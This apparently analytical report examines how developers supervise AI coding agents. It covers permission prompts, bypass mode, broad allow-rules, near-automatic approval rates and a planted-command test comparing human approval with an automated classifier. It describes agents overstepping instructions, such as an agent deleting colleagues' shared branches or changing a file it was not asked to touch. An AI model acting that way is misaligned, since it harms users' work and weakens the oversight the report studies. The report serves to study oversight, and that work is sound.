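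The case shows that one expert could work this way, but it is much weaker evidence that the speed can last. The number of commits rose while the professor built the first working versions and fell once he turned to making the system robust. That may be normal for such a project, or it may be a sign that he now had to do work he had postponed. The case was not compared with a similar project that relied on ordinary review. He also started from scratch, and the company data suggest that AI helps most with new code. Twelve weeks is too short to find out how easily anyone else could maintain the 420,000 lines that agents wrote for him.

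The approach also depends on someone who can tell a one-off mistake from a sign that a rule is missing. The professor had worked as a software engineer for five years before he turned to research, and Davis and colleagues think this kind of judgement is the scarce resource once code is easy to produce. Some rules are easy to automate, such as one requiring enough contrast between the text on a slide and its background. It is much harder to write a check for whether the written description of a diagram tells a blind student what the lecturer meant to show, because that depends on the course and the audience.

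## What usage records show about the autonomy developers grant

Merges and reverts don't show how much freedom agents had while producing the code. Usage logs and settings files show whether a session ran without permission prompts, how long the agent worked before it stopped, and when the user interrupted it. They don't show whether anyone watched the screen or read the code afterwards.

Anthropic supplies most of these data because it can see how people use Claude Code. It also has a commercial interest in them, since agents that work longer use more of what it sells. Outside researchers have checked some of its figures on how long agents work and how often users interrupt them, but not those on permission settings.

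### Auto-approval among new and experienced users

The main source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers interactive Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran on full auto-approve, compared with over 40 percent among users with about 750 sessions. Because these are shares of sessions rather than users, they could reflect a few people auto-approving everything or many people doing it for some tasks.

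Anthropic says the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but that it may also reflect the time people need to adjust the settings to their preferences. By default, Claude Code requires approval for each action. Someone who wanted auto-approve from the first day but found the setting in the second week would add to the rise without trusting the agent any more than before.

The users with 750 sessions are also an unusual group. The analysis includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. People who disliked approving commands by hand but were unwilling to let the agent run without approval may have quit using the tool long before reaching 750 sessions.

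The auto-approval rate could rise because users who auto-approve are more likely to keep using the tool. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users auto-approve every session and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the 20 reach 750 sessions but only 15 of the 80 do, the share of auto-approved sessions among those who remain is 10 out of 25, or 40 percent, which is double the original rate even though nobody changed a setting.

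Experience also increases with the date, because nobody in this group could reach 750 sessions until well after September. By then, newer models were available. Anthropic could separate these explanations by following the same users from their first session and comparing newcomers who joined in different months. Some users must have loosened their control, because everyone starts with the prompts on, but the averages don't show how many did so because they came to trust the agent.

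### Monitoring the agent or checking it less

Interruptions rose with experience too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. A turn starts when Claude begins working on an instruction and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that users start by approving each action, which leaves little need to interrupt, and with experience let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

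Experienced users may also be checking less. A developer can refuse a bad command at a permission prompt, but in an auto-approved session can stop it only by interrupting. A developer who switches to auto-approval could therefore interrupt more often while correcting the agent less often overall. A fair comparison would count refusals and interruptions together.

The two averages may reflect different people's behavior. Suppose that experienced users interrupt 3 percent of turns in the 40 percent of sessions they auto-approve, and 13 percent of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is 9 percent (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 13), the rate Anthropic found. Yet in this example, users who auto-approve interrupt less than beginners do. Anthropic would need to report the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone to rule this out.

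Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7 percent, the user had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of how closely the user supervises.

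Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check in *SWE-chat*, for which they collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to record their work with coding agents and publish the logs. About 69 percent of the data came from Claude Code. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, a rate that stayed stable over the months of the study. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding, because the average can stay stable as new people join even if each user's rate rises over time.

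Users objected far more often after the agent had finished than while it was working. About 46 percent of prompts led to a correction, a rejection or a report of failure, based on a model's classification of the conversations. The rate was much the same in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, so these developers had not become passive as they left more of the writing to the agent. Such sessions grew from under 20 percent of the total in February to over 50 percent in recent months.

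However, developers can complain that a button doesn't work without having read any code. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on each commit and found 0.47 new warnings per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.15 when the developer shared the writing. Differences in the kinds of project could explain part of the gap, and a warning is not always a real vulnerability. Still, frequent objections evidently did not keep the warning rate down.

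Anthropic also counts Claude's own questions as a kind of oversight, and reports that on complex tasks Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, people interrupted Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification, which it did in only about 3 percent of turns. The two studies covered different users and periods and may have counted questions differently. Even in Anthropic's data, only 11 percent of Claude's stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action, while 35 percent were to offer the user a choice of approaches.

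The interruptions show that many experienced users are still present and paying some attention, but not that this attention protects as well as approving each action would. If it does, interruptions of auto-approved sessions should be much more common when the agent is about to do something harmful than when it is doing routine work.

### Skill at the task

A developer with hundreds of sessions may still know little about the current task. In Anthropic's report on expertise, a model rated users' expertise in each session on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner.

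In a typical novice session, each prompt led to about five actions by Claude, compared with about 12 in a typical expert session. Most of that gap disappears after adjustment for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model. With those adjustments, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9 percent more actions per prompt. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41 percent, compared with an unadjusted gap of 140 percent.

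Users with more expertise also got better results. About 15 percent of novice sessions met Anthropic's strictest test of success, which required evidence such as passing tests or a commit, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. This fits the idea that skilled users give the agent more to do because they know how to direct it. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users whose sessions went smoothly may have looked more expert than they were. The number of actions per prompt also doesn't show permission settings, because an expert could have approved all 12 actions by hand.

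The report gives some support to the concern about which users stay with Claude Code. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 percent of those with novices ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else. If those novices stop using Claude Code, the remaining users will look more capable and perhaps more willing to delegate, even if no individual has changed.

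### How long agents work without stopping

In Anthropic's February study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and fluctuated only between 40 and 55. Nearly every other percentile below the 99th was also relatively stable, but the longest turns grew longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January. Only one turn in a thousand exceeds that percentile, which is roughly one turn in every 250 sessions, because a typical session has about four turns.

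The length of the longest turns rose smoothly. Anthropic argues that it would have jumped with each new model release if better models alone had caused the increase, and suggests that other factors contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to Claude Code itself.

The smooth rise is good evidence that the longest turns did not jump with each new model, but better models could still be the main cause. Users switch to a new model at different times and may take weeks to discover what it can do, so a series of sudden improvements can produce a gradual curve. Anthropic also plotted a seven-day average, which blurs any jump. And a better model may finish the same work sooner, which would offset some of the time added by users giving it harder tasks.

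After mid-January, the longest turns got somewhat shorter. Anthropic notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, saw a rebound in the same chart when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6. If that reading is right, model releases may affect turn length more than the smooth rise suggested.

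Later data from another source show a more uneven pattern. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* examined Claude Code records from client companies of the analytics vendor Jellyfish in spring 2026. With Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile of turn length stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes. With its successor, Opus 4.7, the figure started lower, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90 by late April. This fits the idea that people need time to explore a new model, though a few unusual tasks can easily change a measure based on one turn in a thousand.

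Long turns don't necessarily involve much independent work. In a small sample, Jellyfish Research found an agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another simply checked something every ten minutes. The company reports that people were barely involved in 83 percent of the longest turns, compared with 9 percent of ordinary ones, but this is almost true by definition because a turn ends when the person steps in.

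The largest data set comes from GitHub Copilot. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from 3.2 million users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds. The agent, not the user, started 87 percent of the calls to the language model, a share the paper describes as a measure of autonomy.

This percentage mostly reflects how an agent's loop works. The data contain 760.5 million model calls in 95.1 million turns, or about eight per turn. The user's prompt triggers the first call, and the harness makes the other seven, or 87.5 percent. The share would be the same if the user had approved every action, and Liu and colleagues do not list approvals among the data fields.

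Their records are more useful for showing what agents do during a turn. Reading files accounted for 35 percent of tool calls and running terminal commands for 17 percent, so a long chain of actions may contain few that could do harm. About 9 percent of turns were long loops of failures and retries, with a median of 36 model calls. An agent in such a loop is working without its user's help, but probably not because the user chose to trust it with a difficult task.

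### Whether models could handle more autonomy

Anthropic believes its models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". As evidence, it cites the smooth growth of the longest turns and its own staff's experience. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

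Anthropic also compares the longest turns with tests by METR, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. At the time of the study, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but takes them to suggest that users give the models less autonomy than they could handle.

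Comparing the length of agents' turns with METR's estimate of the length of tasks they can complete is a poor way to judge whether developers grant them enough autonomy. METR's figure measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs. If an agent can do five hours of human work in 20 minutes, its turn will last 20 minutes even if the user gives it complete freedom. The figure also assumes a 50 percent success rate, so half the attempts fail, and failures in METR's tests have no real-world consequences. At work, an agent might complete the task but delete someone else's files along the way.

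The evidence from Anthropic's staff is stronger, because results improved as people intervened less. But the agent improved over the same months, so employees may have intervened less because there was less to correct. That would be a sensible response to a better tool, but it wouldn't show that they should have given the agent even more autonomy. Anthropic could test whether more autonomy would help by granting it in randomly chosen sessions and comparing success rates and harm with other sessions.

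The case for more autonomy is strongest when mistakes are easy to undo. Anthropic also studied individual tool calls made through its public interface for developers, about half of them in software engineering, and judged that only 0.8 percent were irreversible. If those actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.992^100) of taking at least one that it could not undo. Most irreversible actions would do no damage, since they include things like sending a routine email to a customer.

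### Allow-rules and bypass mode

Saved settings show more directly what developers let an agent do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Five percent had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent had one for an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

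Anthropic appears to give all three figures as shares of active command-line users. If so, nearly everyone who had written a rule had a very broad one (48 of the 49.5 percent). The wording could also mean that the 5 and 43 percent are shares of only those who had written a rule, in which case about 24 percent of active users had a very broad one. Either way, many developers had given the agent much more freedom than someone who allows only a code formatter.

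The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A saved rule stays in place until someone deletes it, so the share can keep rising even if users write new rules no more often than before. Some users may also have forgotten the rules they saved.

Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These are very different choices, because "don't ask again" may cover only a harmless command that the agent runs all day. The figure also counts people who did either just once, so it is weak evidence of how most of them normally work.

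Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, although users may have changed the setting later in some of them. Agents could probably run almost any command unchecked in more than 25 percent of sessions, because a broad allow-rule has much the same effect as bypass mode, even in a session that starts with prompts on. Some of these sessions may have run inside a sandbox, which would limit the damage an agent could do.

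Comparing the 25 percent from June with the 20 to 40 percent from February would not show whether autonomy had gone up or down. The February figures are for people who had signed up since September and include every session without manual approval. The June figure covers only bypass mode, and by then users could choose auto mode instead.

### Approval rates and rejected plans

When developers see a permission prompt, they nearly always approve it. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93 percent, then 97 percent in its August announcement, so refusals fell from 7 percent of prompts to 3 percent. The agent may have made fewer bad requests, or users may have become less attentive. The mix of prompts may also have changed, because people who switch to bypass mode or save a broad allow-rule no longer see many of the prompts they used to answer.

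Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate to suggest that many users click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the rate alone doesn't establish it. Two developers could each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands, and each refuse 30. Suppose one refuses all 10 dangerous commands and 20 pointless ones, while the other refuses 30 harmless commands and approves everything dangerous. Both have an approval rate of 97 percent, but only the first has protected the project. Telling them apart requires knowing which commands were dangerous, as Anthropic did in a later experiment with paid testers.

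The same users are much more likely to say no when Claude presents a plan for approval, rejecting 39 percent of plans. This fits the earlier finding that people make most of the decisions about what to do and leave Claude most of the decisions about how to do it.

A careful developer would reject far fewer commands than plans. A plan is a proposal in ordinary language, and a developer may turn it down because they prefer another approach or have just thought of something to add. Rejecting a plan early also saves a lot of wasted work. Most commands are small steps towards a goal the developer has already accepted, so a low rejection rate for commands doesn't necessarily mean that developers should reject more of them.

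Reading the plan doesn't make the commands safe either. In the earlier case of the old branches, a developer could have read a sensible plan closely and still not known which copies the agent would delete.

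## What developers say they delegate, approve and check

Usage records show that a developer approved a command, but not whether the developer had read it. Researchers can ask about this in surveys and interviews. The answers depend on memory and on how people like to see themselves, so they are only a rough guide to how much checking goes on. They are more useful for finding out whether people who check the code an agent writes also check the actions it takes, and whether those who grant more autonomy take more precautions.

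### Where developers want to keep control

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers where they wanted AI to play the biggest role in their work over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers emailed 8,000 developers, received 1,193 responses and kept 448. Most of the responses they removed had nothing of substance in the text boxes, so the sample probably leans towards developers with firm opinions about AI.

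The 448 developers gave 1,535 answers about particular tasks. Three AI models from different companies sorted each answer by the most autonomy the developer would accept, and the majority decided. Two researchers sorted a sample by hand and largely agreed with the models. The scale had five levels:

1. AI plays no part.
2. AI makes suggestions.
3. AI does the work, but the developer must approve the result.
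4. AI decides and acts, and the developer can overrule it.
5. AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

Developers accepted at most the third level in 74 percent of answers, the fourth in 10 percent and the fifth in 16 percent. When an answer fell between two levels, the researchers counted the lower one, which could overstate how many developers insist on approval. But only about 8 percent of answers were ambiguous in this way, so even if all of them belonged at a higher level, the share at the third level or below would be at least 66 percent.

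How much autonomy developers accepted depended on the task. They mostly limited AI to suggestions in design and planning, and in a mixed group of tasks that included mentoring, communication and learning. They accepted the most autonomy in testing, code review and security, where the odds of accepting a higher level were 67 percent greater than for writing and fixing code. Those tasks are safeguards, so some developers would let AI take over part of the checking as well as the work, though most developers still wanted the final say.

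Developers with more AI experience and a greater tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, while years in software engineering made no clear difference. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, which fits the earlier argument that people take fewer risks when they would bear more of the loss. But accountability had no clear effect on whether they insisted on approving the result. Developers who found a task more demanding were more willing to give up that approval. One wrote that they loved coding but had too much work to keep doing it all themselves.

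These answers describe what developers want rather than what they actually do. Someone who wants to approve every result may already be accepting permission prompts without reading them. "Approval" here also mostly means approving a finished piece of work, such as a set of tests, rather than each command the agent ran to produce it.

### How experienced developers controlled agents in 2025

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) got closer to actual behaviour in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* by watching 13 developers work with agents between August and October 2025. The title refers to "vibe coding", in which people trust the AI to build software and don't read its code. Each developer had at least three years of professional experience and brought a real task from a job or side project. The researchers watched each developer work and talk through the task for about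 45 minutes, then interviewed them.

Nine of the 13 developers carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working outside their expertise, mainly checked whether the program behaved correctly, without necessarily reading the code. The last used the agent to explain an unfamiliar project and rewrote the code by hand.

The developers also kept the agent's assignments small. Two had plans with more than 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Across all 13 developers, the average was 2.1 steps per prompt. A developer who checks the result after every two steps has less to review each time and can catch a mistake before many later steps build on it.

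Huang and colleagues also surveyed 99 experienced developers. On average, they said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time. Twenty-three said agents were unsuitable for producing finished code in one attempt without changes or verification, while five said they were suitable. One respondent said they read every line before accepting it.

Both samples probably make developers look more careful than they generally are. People tend to work more carefully when researchers are watching, and a single 45-minute session can't show whether they stay as careful over weeks of use. The researchers looked for experienced developers who were having some success with agents. They found the survey respondents through GitHub projects, many of them related to AI, and only about 6 percent of the people they invited responded. The survey also asked what respondents cared about in software before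 it asked what they cared about when using agents, and the researchers acknowledge that this order may have influenced the answers.

### Cost as a limit on autonomy

Developers may also limit an agent for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. The third-quarter 2026 edition of SlashData's *AI Developer Tools Benchmark* drew on a survey of 2,063 developers. Only 7 percent said nothing limited the autonomy they gave agents, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Thirty-four percent said they were held back by the difficulty of estimating a task's cost before the agent started.

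The major vendors are moving from fixed subscriptions to usage-based pricing, and developers can't know in advance how many steps an agent will take. In interviews with SlashData, heads of engineering described developers who used up their token allowance early and had trouble getting more. Fifteen percent of survey respondents said they would move most of their work to another tool within six months if that tool made their costs lower or easier to predict.

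SlashData argues that the main limits on autonomy concern control, not the agents' ability. It says developers worry about which information and systems an agent can reach, how much code it changes and what it costs. SlashData writes the benchmark for tool vendors, and it proposes that they show a likely price and a maximum before each task. That would help with budgets, but some developers would presumably then let agents do more, even though the agents would be no more reliable and nobody would be checking them more closely.

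Agents are also gaining more power to change things. Among survey respondents who build with agents, the share who gave them write access rose from 52 to 89 percent in a year, according to AI Engineer, which runs a conference for people who build AI products. Many of those agents may do work other than coding. The most common controls were human approval and limits on what agents could do, so much depends on how carefully people review what they approve.

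### A survey that asked about code and actions separately

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked the same developers both how they reviewed code and how they approved actions. They recruited people who were using coding agents in August and September 2026, first through social media and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and then through Prolific, a platform for paid studies. Participants could receive $6.

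Paid online surveys attract bots and people who are after the money, so the researchers screened the responses. They removed 122 of 583 submissions for reasons such as duplicate answers, failed attention checks and, in five cases, respondents identifying themselves as bots or language models.

The survey was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, but completion times in the social media group fell into two clusters, one much faster than the other. A response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either cluster, so the researchers next removed the 251 responses from this group that took less than 13 minutes. They then read 38 suspicious responses and excluded seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

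That left 203 developers, 124 from social media and referrals and 79 from Prolific. The time limit removed about two-thirds of the social media responses that had passed the basic checks. It probably excluded some genuine respondents who answered quickly, and may have kept some fake ones who answered slowly. The main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, which is reassuring because the time limit removed no one from Prolific.

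Almost two-thirds of the respondents lived in the United States, and only about half worked as software developers or engineers. About half used agents every day. Most used several agents, and 79 percent used Claude Code. The researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample, so the percentages apply to these respondents and not to developers in general.

### Differences between developers and between tasks

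Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). 53 percent chose a 4 or 5 for testing, and 34 percent did for planning. But the ratings for each activity covered the whole scale. Even for testing, 12 percent closely supervised the agent, while 13 percent let it plan independently.

Wu and colleagues used a statistical model to break down the variation in these ratings. Differences in how much autonomy developers grant overall accounted for 27.6 percent (confidence interval 22.7 to 32.7 percent). Average differences between activities accounted for only 2.1 percent (0.4 to 4.8 percent). The model left the other 70.3 percent unexplained.

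The unexplained variation may include many deliberate choices. Suppose one developer gives testing a 5 and planning a 2, while another does the reverse. Both developers and both activities average 3.5, so the model would attribute none of the variation to the developer or the activity, even though each developer treats the two activities differently. The result therefore means that developers don't agree on which tasks deserve more autonomy, but each may still take the task into account.

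Some of the 27.6 percent may arise because some people choose high or low numbers on any scale. Permission settings could also contribute, because many agents apply one setting to a whole session or project, whatever the task.

The Microsoft survey found a similar pattern, even though some of its differences between tasks were large. Together, the kind of task, the developer's view of it and the traits that Choudhuri and colleagues recorded explained about 7 percent of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Including the remaining differences between individuals raised this to 49 percent.

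Developers agree less about which activities need close supervision than we would expect if they set autonomy mainly by how much damage an agent could do. This may be because the activities are broad. "Testing" can mean running a harmless check on a laptop or trying out a change on a live database, so two developers may each have good reason to rate it differently. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on which actions an agent may take freely, which need approval and who checks the effects, instead of leaving this to each person's habits.

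### Careful code review and loose action approval

Respondents also said how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. These included reading passwords and other secrets, accessing the internet or connected tools, changing production settings, and running destructive commands. Overall, 64 percent often approved at least one type without close review.

Many respondents who say they read the agent's code closely also say they often let its actions through without a close look. Among the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent let actions through this way, compared with 67 percent of the other 97. The odds were 23 percent lower for the careful reviewers, but the confidence interval runs from 59 percent lower to 42 percent higher. Careful code reviewers may be somewhat more careful about actions too, but the sample is too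 small to tell.

"At least one type" is a low bar, because it covers developers who examine every destructive command but often approve web searches without close review, as well as those who approve everything that way. For individual types of action, the share of respondents who often approved without close review ranged from 21 percent (reading secrets) to 36 percent (using the internet or connected tools). Respondents' overall code-review habits did not predict how carefully they approved any of the seven types.

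Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the types of action without close review, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check. That may help with a command that changes files, but a diff wouldn't show that the agent had read a password. Perhaps people who inspect diffs are more careful in general.

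These results are mostly consistent with the close control that Huang and colleagues saw a year earlier, because controlling an agent's code is separate from controlling its actions. The developers in 2025 controlled the plan, the size of each step and the code that came back. Huang and colleagues did not systematically study how they answered permission prompts, although two participants did reject software packages that the agent tried to install. A developer could work exactly as those developers did and still approve the deletion of a colleague's branch, because the deletion would not appear in the code under review.

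The 2026 respondents' reasons for intervening are consistent with this. Sixty-five percent stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 percent because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 percent did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be less common than misunderstandings, but developers who mainly watch for incorrect solutions could easily miss a dangerous step when the agent seems to be solving the task correctly.

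Huang and colleagues also saw that an agent can go beyond its instructions without writing bad code. The participant who was rewriting an unfamiliar project by hand asked the agent to draw diagrams of the project's structure, and the agent changed a file he was working on. He noticed because he had the file open, and would have been much less likely to notice a change on a server.

The samples also differ. Huang and colleagues chose experienced developers and watched most of them work in areas they knew, while Wu and colleagues accepted any adult who used a coding agent. Developers may also have become less careful in the year between the studies, or agents may have earned more trust. The studies can't show such a change because their participants and questions were different.

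### More autonomy, but not more safeguards

Wu and colleagues found no evidence that developers who give an agent more autonomy make up for it by checking the remaining prompts more closely or restricting what the agent can reach.

The researchers compared autonomy in each of the 11 activities with approval habits for each of the seven types of action, for a total of 77 pairs. In 48 of them, developers who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. The correlations were weak to moderate, ranging from 0.16 to 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 48 results are not independent, because they all come from the same 203 people, and someone who is relaxed about one type of action is probably relaxed about others.

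The two questions also overlap somewhat. Letting an agent work independently partly means not examining everything it does, so some correlation is to be expected. But Wu and colleagues point out that autonomy in documentation and research was unrelated to approval habits, which suggests that the questions measured at least partly different things. The connection was most consistent for planning, architecture, and security and compliance work, where more autonomy went with looser approval of all seven types of action.

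The researchers then tested whether autonomy was related to the use of safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access, requiring approval or warnings before risky actions, and requiring extra human review of high-risk changes. None of the 110 pairs they tested were significantly related. About half of all respondents restricted access, but those who gave agents more autonomy were not detectably more likely to do so.

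This is the most direct survey evidence that safeguards do not grow with autonomy. However, it compares people at one moment and does not track what each person did as they loosened control. With about 200 respondents and 110 tests, the researchers could also have missed a weak relationship. But if most developers who granted a lot of autonomy had first moved their agents into restricted environments, the pattern should have been strong enough to detect.

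The survey did not ask about allow-rules, which makes the answers about approval harder to interpret. A developer who has saved narrow rules for routine commands is prompted only for unusual ones, so approving those without reading them is risky. Another may be prompted every time the agent runs a test, and can sensibly approve most of those requests at a glance. Both might say that they often approve commands without close review. Wu and colleagues treat this kind of approval as a habit and accept that it can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions.

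Few respondents had a way to catch what they missed, since only 20 percent logged or audited the agent's actions. Sixty-nine percent agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with what agents produce.

### Developers who know about incidents

Developers in this survey who knew of problems with agents tended to approve actions less carefully than those who reported none. Seventy-three percent of respondents knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as code that contained passwords. Of these 147 developers, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of the 46 who reported none.

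Heavy use could explain this, since heavy users have more chances to hear about incidents and to tire of prompts. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and how they were recruited. The odds of approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high among those who knew of an incident, with a confidence interval from 1.32 to 5.78. Starting from 43 percent, an odds ratio of 2.76 would bring the share to about 68 percent, so the adjustment removed little of the difference. The interval is wide because few respondents knew of no incident.

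Loose approval may cause some of the incidents, since learning about an accident seems unlikely to make people careless. The question covered worrying practices as well as serious breaches, and respondents may have had their own projects in mind. A developer who lets an agent read secrets without checking is more likely to find a secret in the code later.

How closely developers review an agent's actions may also depend on the kind of work they do. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than others to approve six of the seven types of action without close review. They may have more formal checks later in the process, which would make each permission request seem less important. Or their agents may ask for permission so often that the developers stop reading the requests.

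Another possibility is that informed developers watch the agent and interrupt it when necessary, instead of studying each prompt. Anthropic's usage records are consistent with this, since experienced users both auto-approved and interrupted more, but they don't show whether interrupting prevents as much harm as studying each prompt. Finally, the result may reflect some people's habit of ticking more boxes and choosing higher numbers whatever the question. It held when Wu and colleagues excluded 12 respondents who had given the same answer for all seven types of action, but this would catch only the most obvious cases.

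More than 60 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets, excessive permissions and unsafe commands. Those who were more concerned were somewhat more likely to take certain privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from a prompt, but no more likely to use the safeguards in the survey. This evidence gives companies little reason to expect that warning developers after an accident will be enough to make them approve actions more carefully.

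### Pressure to keep up

Many developers feel pressure to use AI, which is consistent with the accounts of employers' targets and rankings. Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, found that about four in ten developers used AI more often than they needed to because they felt it was expected of them. About six in ten said their employer treated AI use as a measure of productivity, according to ITPro's *'Speeding up coding alone won't translate into business outcomes'*. Half of the developers spent at least four hours a week managing AI output. Unnecessary use adds to that work and leaves less time to check the code that matters.

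Wu and colleagues came closer to measuring whether developers check AI too little, as distinct from using it too often. Half of their respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who felt more pressure to keep up with others were more likely to agree, but the correlation was weak (0.207, confidence interval 0.063 to 0.347).

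A correlation of that size leaves many exceptions. If the answers followed a bell curve, a developer who felt more pressure than the median respondent would have about a 57 percent chance of also being above the median for approving such code, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

The survey also can't show that pressure caused the approvals, because it asked about both at the same time. Developers who approve code they don't understand may start to feel that they are falling behind colleagues who do understand theirs, or something else could cause both. Respondents who found it mentally demanding to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand, and they also tended to feel more pressure to keep up. A developer with too many projects could easily report all three, even if colleagues had no influence.

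Researchers could ask developers about pressure every week and see whether approvals become less careful after it rises. An employer could go further by removing a usage ranking for randomly chosen teams, then comparing how closely those teams and the others review code.

The correlation also doesn't connect pressure to autonomy, because it concerns accepting code, not what the agent may do without asking. One respondent complained that AI added more work than it saved but said "we are very pressured to use it". The respondent was describing pressure to use an agent and didn't mention how much it was allowed to do alone.

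### What developers want before granting more autonomy

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy. They sorted 175 written answers into four categories, and an answer could fall into more than one. Three of the category names come from a respondent who wanted autonomy to be "bounded, observable and reversible". The table applies each category to the earlier case of the agent that tried to delete branches from a shared server.

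| Agents should be | In the case of the deleted branches | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The agent understands that the user may have meant only the local copies | 66% |
| Observable | The agent shows that the command will affect the server, and keeps a record | 35% |
| Bounded | The agent's login does not allow it to delete shared branches | 34% |
| Reversible | The developer can restore the branches afterwards | 19% |

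Most developers wanted agents that get the work right, but 59 percent of answers mentioned at least one of three other things: limits on the agent, being able to see what it does, and being able to reverse its actions. The survey asked about autonomy and, separately, about the one thing respondents would fix or add. Among the 90 people who answered both questions, 32 percent mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, compared with 12 percent when asked for a single improvement. The shares for being able to see what the agent does were 28 and 14 percent. The shares for reliability and reversibility each differed little between the two questions. Part of the difference in the other answers may arise because people who can name only one improvement will choose the most important.

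Reliability is also the condition developers can do least about, since it depends largely on the companies that make the agents. Developers can set many of the limits themselves, for example by giving the agent a login with fewer rights. One respondent wanted to decide exactly what the agent could access, change, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". A restricted login already provides much of that control, although it takes work to set up and may block something the agent needs.

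Developers don't necessarily decide how much autonomy to grant based on what they say they would need. If they granted autonomy only once an agent was properly limited, those who granted more of it should have reported more safeguards, but they didn't. Some may have decided that the agent was reliable enough without more safeguards. That would be reasonable for work that is easy to undo, but a more reliable agent also gives people less practice at catching the remaining failures, as Bainbridge warned about industrial automation.

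Wu and colleagues suggest that agents should preview which files and systems an action will affect, and keep a record that is as easy to review as a diff. In the branches case, a prompt reading "this will delete 14 branches that your colleagues also use" would be much harder to approve by mistake than a line of code containing a pattern. The researchers have not tested whether previews improve developers' decisions or only make developers more confident in the decisions they already make.

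## A controlled test of human approval against an automated check

Surveys and usage records can't measure how often developers catch a dangerous command, because nobody knows how many of the commands they approved were dangerous. So Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each session of a coding study, then gave the same commands to auto mode's classifier. It published the results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

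### One planted command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

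The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
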